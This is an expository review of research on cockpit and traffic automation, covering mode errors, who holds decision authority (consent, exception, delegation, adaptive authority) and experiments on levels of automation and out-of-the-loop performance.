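The crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. Their autopilot had a pitch mode, which determined how the aircraft climbed, and an altitude capture, which, if armed, stopped the climb at a selected height. Near that height, the autopilot switched itself to a third setting, ALT CAP, to level off smoothly, which disarmed the capture.

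| When | What the captain did | What the autopilot did | What the mode display showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2,100 feet | Selected 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Armed the capture and began to climb | ALT, meaning that the capture was armed |
| Passing 4,000 feet | Pressed the button for a climb at constant airspeed | Changed the pitch mode and left the capture armed | ALT, with the new pitch mode |
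| Three seconds later | Nothing | Switched to ALT CAP and disarmed the capture | ALT CAP as the pitch mode, and a blank where ALT had been |
| A tenth of a second later | Turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Left ALT CAP and climbed at the new rate, with no capture armed | Vertical speed as the pitch mode, and still a blank |
| Passing 5,000 feet | Said "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm" and pressed altitude hold | Levelled off at about 5,500 feet | Altitude hold, while a voice warning repeated "altitude" |

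The captain realized something was wrong when the aircraft flew through the altitude he had selected, but his explanation was wrong. The capture had armed, and he had cancelled the levelling-off that followed when he turned the wheel. A few seconds earlier, the same turn would have changed only the rate of climb.

A clearer ALT CAP label would not have prevented the error, because nobody can read a new label and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second. The display could have shown the captain beforehand that the change was close, or afterwards that nothing would now stop the climb, since at 4,000 feet per minute he had roughly 15 seconds before he reached 5,000 feet. A change in decision control might also have worked. The captain had asked for a faster climb, not a different altitude, so the autopilot could have kept the 5,000-foot limit until he removed it.

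Rushby and his co-authors showed how designers could find such surprises in advance. They drew one diagram of the autopilot's behaviour and another of what a pilot might plausibly believe, which was that an armed capture stays active until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. A program called a model checker then tried every possible sequence of inputs and looked for points where the two diagrams differed. It found the captain's sequence in a fraction of a second. It also found a new surprise in a version of the autopilot meant to correct the problem, and another in a further revision. The method depends on guessing the pilot's beliefs correctly, but the results suggest that changing one rule at a time may only replace one surprise with another.

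### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on their studies and on conversations with pilots, instructors and designers to describe aspects of cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short". The automation is strong because it has the authority to fly long sequences and change mode without a new instruction. It is silent when its displays give crews little notice of what it is doing. The difficulty of directing it had appeared in the 1994 experiment, where seven of the twenty pilots couldn't say how to leave the approach mode.

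Wiener's three questions are all about transparency, but Woods and Sarter's longer list of pilots' remarks includes a question about decision control: "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

The crew of an Airbus A300-600 had both problems at once at Nagoya in 1994. Olson describes how the copilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot used the pitch trim to raise the nose while the pilots pushed it down with the elevator. They didn't work out what was opposing them, and pushing against the autopilot didn't override it on that version of the aircraft. The aircraft pitched up almost to the vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. If the crew knew how to disconnect the autopilot, a clear message that it was trimming the nose up might have prompted them to do so.

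Woods and Sarter argued that showing people a machine's reasoning doesn't help them much if they can only accept its plan or reject it and do the whole job themselves. The users of Woods's hypothetical consultant had only those two choices. Woods and Sarter wanted pilots to be able to correct part of a plan and leave the rest to the machine. However, they had earlier doubted that every crew member and machine should have to agree to each input, because so much checking would add to the work that automation should reduce. Such agreement is a form of the consent that later experiments tested.

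Woods and Sarter also suggested that a better display should report when the automation is having difficulty, when it is nearing the limit of its authority, or when it and the pilot are moving the same control surface in opposite directions. Norman's imaginary first officer would have said something similar. A tone every time the autopilot moved the trim would be too much. They left open how a machine could detect when it was in enough difficulty to interrupt a busy crew.

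By this time, the argument about overautomation had opponents. In 1997, a speaker from Airbus attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" partly to clear misuse of automation, and complained of specialists who were against automation as such. Woods and Sarter thought both sides were wrong to treat the pilot and the machine as separate components and ask which had failed. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes.

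Woods and Sarter's diagnosis of a breakdown in coordination directs attention to the moment in the altitude overshoot when the captain and the autopilot stopped working towards the same altitude. Blaming the captain would lead to a recommendation for more training, although his request for a faster climb was reasonable. Blaming the amount of automation would lead to removing the capture, which prevents overshoots when it works. The overshoot also met the three conditions under which Woods and Sarter found such surprises most likely: the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot's understanding had gaps, and feedback was weak.

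This diagnosis can fit almost any accident in hindsight, because Woods and Sarter held that every failure has several contributing causes. Remarks collected from pilots and instructors also can't show how often coordination breaks down. Woods and Sarter acknowledged that most breakdowns had no serious consequences, because crews usually recovered, and that only future data would show whether breakdowns accounted for a growing share of the risk.

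### Billings's principles

Charles Billings, then at NASA, based his approach on responsibility. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls him saying that you cannot hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority. Woods had described the same problem among users of expert systems. Billings's principles for human-centred automation begin with the pilot's command of the aircraft and derive the need for information from it. The last column below applies these principles to the altitude overshoot.

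| Principle | Factor | In the overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| The human operator must be in command | Decision control | Only the captain can remove the 5,000-foot limit |
| To command effectively, the operator must be involved | Decision control | The captain has an active part in managing the climb |
| To be involved, the operator must be informed | Transparency | The display says that no limit remains |
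| The operator must be able to monitor the automation | Transparency | He can check the expected levelling-off against the clearance |
| Automation must be predictable | Mainly transparency | The wheel has the same effect throughout the climb |
| Automation must be able to monitor the operator | Neither, since the machine is watching the person | The autopilot questions an input that conflicts with the selected altitude |
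| Each must know the other's intent | Transparency, in both directions | The autopilot treats 5,000 feet as the captain's goal |

The order of the first three principles makes transparency a condition of effective command, because a pilot must be informed to be properly involved and must be involved to be really in command. The order doesn't settle how much command the pilot should have. Billings noted that the ground proximity warning only advises the pilot and leaves the escape manoeuvre to her. Some newer aircraft had envelope protection, which prevents pilots from flying outside set limits. This reduces their authority for the sake of safety, and a strict reading of the first principle would rule it out.

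In his later book *Aviation Automation*, Billings identified the main problems of cockpit automation as complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Autonomy concerns decision control and opacity is a lack of transparency, but complexity and coupling can defeat a pilot who has both authority and a good display. Woods and Sarter wanted manufacturers to simplify the modes and, above all, the automatic changes between them. But airlines used different modes and disagreed about which ones were basic enough to teach, so no single company could decide which to remove.

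## Who may act first: consent, exception and delegation, 1994 to 2012

Under management by consent, the machine must wait for a person's approval before it acts, while under management by exception it acts unless the person intervenes. Woods and Sarter doubted that crews and machines could agree on every input without creating more work than the automation saved.

In a survey published in 2000, 206 airline pilots compared the rules of consent and exception with full automation. They strongly preferred consent, most often giving control as their main reason. They leaned more towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point. Many also complained that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. This matters most under exception, where pilots can influence the automation's decision only by overriding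 it.

### Why pilots approved what they should have refused

Olson and Sarter, who had also run the survey, tested whether pilots could use the rule they preferred in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance combined goals that the aircraft couldn't meet together. In others, the automation implemented a reasonable clearance inappropriately. The researchers also varied time pressure and the display design.

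The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation implemented the clearance, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected.

Suppose a pilot loads a new altitude for a crossing point, and the function also deletes a speed limit further along the route. She looks for the altitude, finds it and presses ACCEPT. She would probably notice if the altitude were missing, but to notice the deleted speed limit, she would have to compare the whole plan with the old one or already suspect that loading an altitude can affect a speed.

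Olson and Sarter attributed the misses to poor feedback combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. A display that highlighted every difference between the old plan and the new one would help with both, because the pilot could find the changes without having to predict them. Time pressure is harder to address through design, because a hurried pilot can press the button without checking the plan and still comply fully with a rule that requires consent.

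Because every descent contained a conflict, the experiment doesn't show how often pilots approve bad actions in ordinary flying. Conflicts are presumably much rarer there, and pilots who seldom find one may check less carefully. All the pilots also worked under consent, so we can't tell whether they would have caught more conflicts with a veto. But the results undermine the main reason pilots gave for preferring consent, since the right to refuse gave them little control over conflicts they hadn't noticed.

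### Too early or too late

Management by exception began as advice to factory managers. In 1911, Frederick Taylor recommended that a manager receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had pointed out the unusually good and bad results. Engineers adopted the idea for supervisory control in the 1970s and gave the assistant's job to a computer. By the 1990s, aviation planners wanted to apply it to air traffic. Under a proposal called "free flight", crews would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

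Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, objected that the planners had not worked out what counts as an exception. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, which a computer can detect. An exception, in their sense, is a judgement that the crews aren't dealing with the anomaly, or soon won't be able to. If one crew is about to turn, the controller has no reason to intervene, but the radar doesn't show this until the turn begins.

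Dekker and Woods studied this judgement before anyone had built the system. They gathered four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, who had studied the future rules in mocked-up handbook pages, around a static radar picture. In the incident they describe most fully, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio, just after its crew had reported starting to climb. Its altitude reporting also failed. The aircraft was heading for its home base but might divert to the nearest suitable airport.

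One controller wanted to take control of all incoming aircraft immediately and space them five miles apart. The others thought this would be "a mad scramble" and that the spacing might be double what was necessary. Another proposal was for every crew to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller would have no use for so many messages. The group then considered controlling only the leading aircraft, until someone pointed out that those behind would still be choosing their own paths and might come into conflict with them. A general warning about the silent aircraft would have helped little, because nobody knew where it was going. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

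The controllers were deciding when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from each, and these choices constrained one another. Early on, they couldn't tell which aircraft the problem would affect, so they would have to restrict many. That would reduce airspace capacity, add to their own work and annoy crews who saw no reason for the restrictions. If they waited, they would know which aircraft were affected but would have time to give detailed instructions to only a few. Dekker and Woods called this a double bind and argued that neither training nor experience could remove it.

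Experience may mislead the controller. If she intervenes early and nothing happens, she can't know whether the intervention was necessary. She may gradually wait longer, until a close call makes her cautious again. An automatic alarm has the same timing problem, because someone has to choose its threshold. A low threshold sets off alarms before there is good reason to act, but with a high one the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. Dekker and Woods preferred a machine that reports growing difficulty before the supervisor has to take over, as Woods and Sarter had for the cockpit.

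This was an exploratory study with six participants, no moving traffic and no time limit. The group didn't try the same incident under existing rules, so some of the difficulty may have come from the lack of moving traffic rather than from management by exception. But whatever the study's size, waiting for more evidence about a developing problem leaves less time to solve it. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults grow because they didn't know how their intervention would interfere with the automatic correction.

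### A suggestion changes the search

A machine that only makes suggestions appears to avoid both problems, since the person still chooses and carries out the action. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested how suggestions affect that choice. Thirty airline pilots used a planning program with maps, weather forecasts and estimates of fuel and arrival time. In each of four cases, they decided whether and how to divert around bad weather.

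Ten pilots had to sketch every route themselves, one navigation point after another, while the computer calculated fuel and time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The last ten had the same tools, but the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

| Case | Route chosen | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
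|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's route, close to the north of a storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | North of the storm, with better winds | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | The computer's eastern route, between two severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | North of an isolated storm | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the first case, all thirty pilots went north, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed further from the storm. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single navigation point. To choose the next leg there, pilots had to zoom in on the map, which showed how close the direct route passed to the forecast storm. Several then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a complete route usually checked it on the national map and saw that it avoided the storm. Both choices were reasonable in this case,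 but pilots who received a suggested route did not have to take the step that led others to question the forecast.

The computer did better in the second case. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never looked at the wind map.

In the third case, the computer's first suggestion was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Four pilots in the automatic group accepted it, although this group had searched most widely. Nine of its ten members worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of those who only sketched. Some of them rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then returned to the computer's route without examining it as strictly. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

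For this reason, Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots fell back on the suggestion after finding a fault in the alternative, rather than accepting it blindly. Giving them more work wouldn't reliably have prevented poor routes. One pilot in the sketching group reached the same poor route by himself, by choosing the best next point each time, and another flew so far east that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

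The paper emphasises that the design led four of the ten pilots who used it to choose a poor plan, but one in ten chose that plan without any suggestion. With groups this small, a difference at least this large would arise about 30% of the time even if the designs had no effect (Fisher's exact test). The first case is much stronger evidence that suggestions influence choices, and the third offers a plausible account of how that influence can do harm. One remedy the paper proposed was to display the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them, but it warned that she might then fail to consider anything else.

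### When there is no time to ask

Consent, veto and advice all depend on the person having time to respond. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot may have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, judge the situation, decide whether to stop and, if so, pull back the throttles. She should abort the take-off if the aircraft has not reached a speed called V1, which crews calculate from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. After V1 it is too late to begin stopping, so she should continue the take-off and make an emergency landing.

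Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, modelled this decision mathematically. As Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation*, the model allows for false alerts and for a pilot who misjudges the situation or hesitates. Wrong and late decisions lead to losses that depend on the circumstances. He calculated the expected loss for each possible division of authority once an alert has sounded, by multiplying the loss from each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

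A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the answer can change during a single take-off run. Suppose 80% of alerts are real and, at low speed, every abort causes 1 unit of harm, mostly delay. A computer that aborts at every alert causes 1 unit of harm per alert. A pilot who has time to recognise the false alerts aborts only for the real ones, causing an average of 0.8 units per alert.

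Near V1, suppose a timely abort means a loss of 5 units, and an abort that starts too late and runs off the runway means a loss of 100. The computer's loss is now 5 units per alert. If the pilot brakes too late in a proportion *h* of real failures, her expected loss is 0.8 × [5(1 − *h*) + 100*h*], or 4 + 76*h*, which exceeds the computer's when *h* is above about 1.3%. If only half of the alerts were real, this threshold would rise to about 5.3%. The calculation favours the pilot, because it assumes that she still recognises every false alert in the last second.

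Inagaki's full model led to a similar conclusion. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation. Inagaki therefore rejected both full automation and permanent human authority for this decision.

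He also considered whether a better display could make it safe to leave the decision to the pilot. The usual message, "Engine failure", means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in an experiment that a message reading "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But such advice can become wrong almost as soon as it appears, which they argued might affect pilots' trust in the machine and confidence in themselves. According to Inagaki, the same researchers also found that a better display alone didn't make decisions as accurate as moving authority between pilot and computer did.

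A machine that acts without approval can still announce what it is doing. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, places this arrangement at level 6.5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, between a machine that allows time for a veto and one that reports afterwards. The person can't stop the action in time, but the announcement is meant to prevent an automation surprise in an emergency.

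### Warning a driver or braking for her

Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, the co-author of the original scale, later applied the same reasoning to cars. In their *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), a computer detects that the car ahead is slowing sharply and that the driver hasn't braked. It can warn her or brake by itself.

A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger, detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds. If the two detections fail independently, the probability of success is the product of three probabilities. Automatic braking removes the third, the driver's response. With invented values of 95%, 99% and 80%, a warning succeeds 75% of the time and automatic braking 94%. Automatic braking can also wait longer for evidence, since it doesn't have to leave the driver time to react.

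These probabilities apply only when the danger is real. If the computer also mistakes 1% of safe situations for dangerous ones, it will intervene needlessly in about 99 of every 10,000 safe situations in which the driver isn't braking. Suppose the driver meets ten real dangers over the same period. Automatic braking would prevent about two more accidents than warnings would, but it would also replace 99 false warnings with sudden stops, each with some risk that the car behind will hit her. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that needless braking is worse than a needless warning. Their conclusion that automatic action is "indispensable" therefore depends on how rare false detections are, which their formulas don't specify.

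In their second example, a driver is about to change lanes and hasn't noticed a faster car coming up behind. The computer can warn her, make the steering wheel harder to turn, or ignore her steering for a while. The last option, which they call hard protection, prevents the most accidents. Inagaki and two colleagues had compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator whose computer made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist when it stops them from doing what they want. The stiffer wheel is a compromise, since the driver can still overrule the computer if she is sure.

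### The case for keeping final authority with people

Billings and others who wanted people to keep final authority could reply that authority and responsibility have to stay together. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If a computer is allowed to ignore the driver's steering, she remains responsible for the car even when she can't control it.

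Their other objection is that a machine may be wrong about when it should take over. Inagaki accepts that hardware, software or data can fail, and that people may then have to monitor the computer's decisions about authority as well as doing their own work. A calculation like his also covers only the errors its author thought to include. The flight-planning program compared routes correctly by its own rules, but those rules made no allowance for a wrong forecast. A US National Research Council committee that debated the question for air traffic control recommended extensive automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to make the decisions, except where certain decision aids could help.

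Inagaki answers with an argument from William Rouse, who worked on early adaptive systems, that the person who most needs a machine's help may be too busy to ask for it. The laboratory evidence doesn't consistently favour either side. In one experiment that Inagaki cites, people who became tired while doing several tasks were less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to. But in another, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate a tracking task.

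The disagreement is partly about what "final" authority means. Inagaki holds that any arrangement from level 6 upwards violates the principle of human authority, because the machine can act without approval. At level 6, however, the person can still veto the action. If final authority means being able to overrule the machine, then level 6 and the stiffer steering wheel both respect it. An automatic system in some combat aircraft comes close to respecting it too. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system warns the pilot to pull up, and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. The strict principle looks weakest in such cases, where the pilot almost certainly wants to avoid the crash and may be unconscious or distracted.

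The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 is a less extreme example. After a ground proximity warning, the crew applied maximum thrust and tried to climb, but they had left the speed brakes extended from their descent. Inagaki argues that an automatic device to retract the brakes could have prevented the crash. Such a device would have acted without the pilots' consent, but in support of their attempt to climb. Cases like the lane change are harder because the machine has to decide that the person's present intention is mistaken.

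### Delegation and the Playbook

If authority moves between person and machine during a task, one of them has to decide when. In adaptable automation, the person decides how much of the work the machine does. In adaptive automation, the machine changes its own share, and may do so in response to an event, to measurements such as the operator's heart rate, or to a model that predicts when the operator will have too much to do.

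Adaptive automation saves the person from managing the machine, but it can also surprise her. When two situations differ only slightly, she may expect the machine to take over in one, but it takes over in the other instead. Frequent switching can also make her perform worse. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and excessively short cycles disrupted performance.

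*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposed a form of adaptable automation based on how people delegate work to one another. A supervisor can give a subordinate a goal and leave the method open, or specify some steps and leave the rest. A machine can accept such instructions only if it and the supervisor share a model of the work, in which large tasks divide into smaller ones. Miller and Parasuraman compared this model to a sports team's playbook. The players already know what each play involves, so the coach can call one by name and still change part of it.

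Christopher Miller had been developing the idea for some years. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) had proposed it for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. For example, an operator might tell three drones to watch a bridge and let them choose their own routes. If she knew of a danger to the north, she could rule out that area without planning each route herself. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's studies had found a similar shortcut in one incident, when they decided that telling aircraft where not to go was sufficient and easier than directing each one.

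Under delegation, Miller and Parasuraman describe a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions across a set of tasks, rather than one number for each decision. Drones, for example, might be allowed to choose their routes and speeds but need approval to enter a particular area. The operator then approves the decisions she cares about, and she gives much of that approval in advance, when she has time to think. She also has a better idea of what the machine will do because she has set its task. A play that contains steps she has forgotten could still surprise her, in the same way as Olson and Sarter's descents.

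In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. They could call automated plays, guide robots manually from point to point, or do both.

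In the first of three experiments, the delegation interface helped participants win more often and finish sooner when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, they performed better when they could mix plays with manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the instructions could be and whether a play could apply to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

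One possible reason is that deciding how much to delegate adds to the workload. A participant with four robots may have time to choose between a play and a manual correction, but one with eight may have too little time to use that flexibility, as Rouse's argument would predict. The third experiment compared flexible interfaces with restricted ones, so it couldn't show whether a machine that adjusted its own share of the work would have done better with eight robots. A later experiment with Army aviators bears more directly on this question because it compared voluntary handoffs with forced ones.

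## Measuring how much to automate, 1995 to 2021

RoboFlag's players could decide from moment to moment how much to delegate to the automation, but most designers have to set this level before anyone uses the machine. From the mid-1990s, experimenters tried to find out how much automation was too much. They suspected that when automation helps people during normal operation, they are worse off if it fails.

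### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem, which Bainbridge had described in process plants, is the difficulty people have in taking over from a machine. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, attributed it to a possible loss of skill and of situation awareness. They gave three reasons why awareness might decline: people monitor a reliable machine poorly and come to trust it too much, they process information passively when they check decisions instead of making them, and automation may change the feedback they receive.

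These reasons call for different remedies. The remedy for poor feedback is a better display, which is a matter of transparency. If the reason is passive processing, a better display may not help much, and the designer would have to give some decisions back to the person.

Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept, and the researchers concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. The experiment therefore supports decision control more than transparency. But it varied the operator's level of control, not the display, so it couldn't show how much awareness a better display would have restored.

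Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, blamed the same problem for several accidents, including the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which only one person aboard survived. The plane crashed because its flaps and slats were wrongly set for take-off. The crew hadn't checked the settings themselves and relied on an automatic warning that didn't work. This case fits the explanation based on trust better than the one based on passive processing, because setting the flaps was still the crew's job and the machine had taken over only part of the checking.

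### Ten levels on one task

If passive processing is the problem, an intermediate level of automation might keep the person involved while the computer still does useful work. Endsley and Kaber looked for such a level by dividing control into four functions and assigning each to the human, the computer or both. Their ten levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's, which described a single decision and when the human is told about it.

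| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
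| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students tried these levels on a simulated task. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was happening and what would happen next.

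While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did the planning and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reported that this joint planning was worse than planning by either one alone. The ranking was different for the number of boxes that reached the centre, which was lowest at levels 7 and 8 and highest under manual control.

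After a failure, students recovered better if they had been helping to carry out the actions. They did worst after levels 3 and 8, where they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. This batch processing had been among the best arrangements in normal running. Kaber and Endsley thought the students recovered poorly because they were looking ahead to future boxes and missed what was happening at the time.

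The findings on situation awareness don't fit the 1995 experiment well. Students understood the state of the task best at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer did some or all of the selecting. The researchers reasoned that selecting took time students could otherwise spend looking. That is plausible for a laboratory task with nothing else to do, but a pilot relieved of a decision may spend the time talking to the air traffic controller instead.

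Feedback can't have stayed constant across the ten levels. A computer that offers options has to display them, so level 5 gave students information about possible strategies that level 3 didn't. The experiment can't show whether joint planning slowed students because they had to share a decision or because they had more to read.

### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more general way to describe such arrangements. They divided automation into four stages modelled on how people process information, and rated each stage separately on a scale from manual to fully automatic. The table applies their model to equipment that monitors and treats a hospital patient.

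| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The equipment displays the readings a nurse selects | It watches all the readings and draws attention to abnormal ones |
| Analysing information | It plots how a reading has changed | It combines the readings into a diagnosis |
| Selecting a decision | It lists possible treatments | It chooses one |
| Carrying out the action | A pump delivers the dose a nurse has set | The pump starts and adjusts the dose by itself |

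The levels are largely independent. A hospital could have a computer make the diagnosis and a doctor choose the treatment, or have a doctor make a diagnosis that triggers an automatic treatment.

To choose among these profiles, the designer first evaluates how each would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, trust and skill. If a profile passes, the designer applies a second set of criteria, including the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The designer then revises the profile and repeats the evaluation.

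For the patient, this might lead to a high level of automation at the first stage, because a nurse can't watch every reading on a ward. If the alarms prove unreliable, nurses will learn to ignore them, and the designer has to revise the level or improve the sensors. A wrong treatment could kill the patient, which is a reason for a low level at the third stage. Holding a steady dose for hours is routine, so the pump can do it as long as a nurse can stop it. The National Research Council committee on air traffic control had reached a similar compromise.

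The profile does not measure transparency separately. Two pumps could have the same levels at all four stages even if only one displays why it changed the dose. The first two stages also overlap with transparency, because automating them usually changes what a person sees. If a designer replaces a diagnosis on the screen with a recommended treatment, the level at the third stage rises, and the doctor may lose the information she needs to judge the recommendation.

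Later researchers combined stages and levels into a single "degree of automation". One machine has a higher degree than another if it automates a stage more fully, reaches a later stage, or does both. This definition ranks machines but doesn't measure how far apart they are, and some pairs can't be ranked. For example, it can't rank a computer that makes the diagnosis and leaves treatment to the doctor against one that selects the treatment after the doctor makes the diagnosis.

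### What eighteen experiments added up to

Wickens called the expected pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but its errors should do more damage.

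Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis. They found eighteen experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, and they ranked the conditions in each from least to most automated. They then ranked the conditions again by their results, counting two as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to +1, when they match. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with either of the others, which don't differ significantly. Two of the three pairs agree with the order of automation and the third is a tie, so tau is 0.82. The researchers then averaged these values across experiments.

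| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the firmest result. The evidence for the losses is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the hypothesis was fairly conclusively confirmed. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. In a test for effects in either direction, the probability of a result at least this strong arising by chance would have been about 6% for performance after a breakdown and 10% for situation awareness, both above the usual 5% limit. The workload result did not meet the paper's own threshold.

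The awareness measure was also a mixture, including both answers to direct questions and mistakes such as following wrong advice, which the researchers took as evidence that a person had lost track of what was happening. But people may follow bad advice for other reasons, as some pilots did in Layton and colleagues' flight-planning study.

### The boundary between analysis and action

The finding the researchers considered most interesting came from six of the experiments, in which the degree of automation rose from helping people analyse a situation to helping them select an action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers proposed that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and advised designers worried about breakdowns to keep people involved in selecting and carrying out actions.

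The advice may be sound, but the figure of −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured how well people did the main task after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, also co-wrote both studies. The other seven experiments with this measure averaged about −0.17. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the data, so the finding needed to be tested on new data.

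Crossing the boundary can also change the feedback. One of the six experiments, by Crocoll and Coury, compared an aid that displayed the status of a situation with one that displayed a recommendation. People who receive only a recommendation have less of a decision to make and less information to make it with. If they do badly when the recommendation is wrong, either difference could be the reason. The meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display altered the trade-off, but cautioned that it had too few experiments to rule this out.

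In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) compared two arrangements that differed mainly in who carried out the last step. Twelve pilots, with between about 100 and 5,500 hours of experience, flew a simulator along a displayed path and watched a panel of lights and gauges. A third task was to find targets on the ground, identify their shapes and fire the right weapon at each. In the fully automated condition, the computer did all of this third task. In the partly automated condition, it found and identified the target and selected a weapon, but the pilot checked its choice and fired.

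Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept control of the weapon, although Hancock had expected full automation to free their attention for these other tasks. He had also predicted that full automation would increase workload by leaving pilots responsible for an action they couldn't control, much like the users of Woods's hypothetical consultant. He concluded that pilots should keep the final decision to fire because doing so improves performance.

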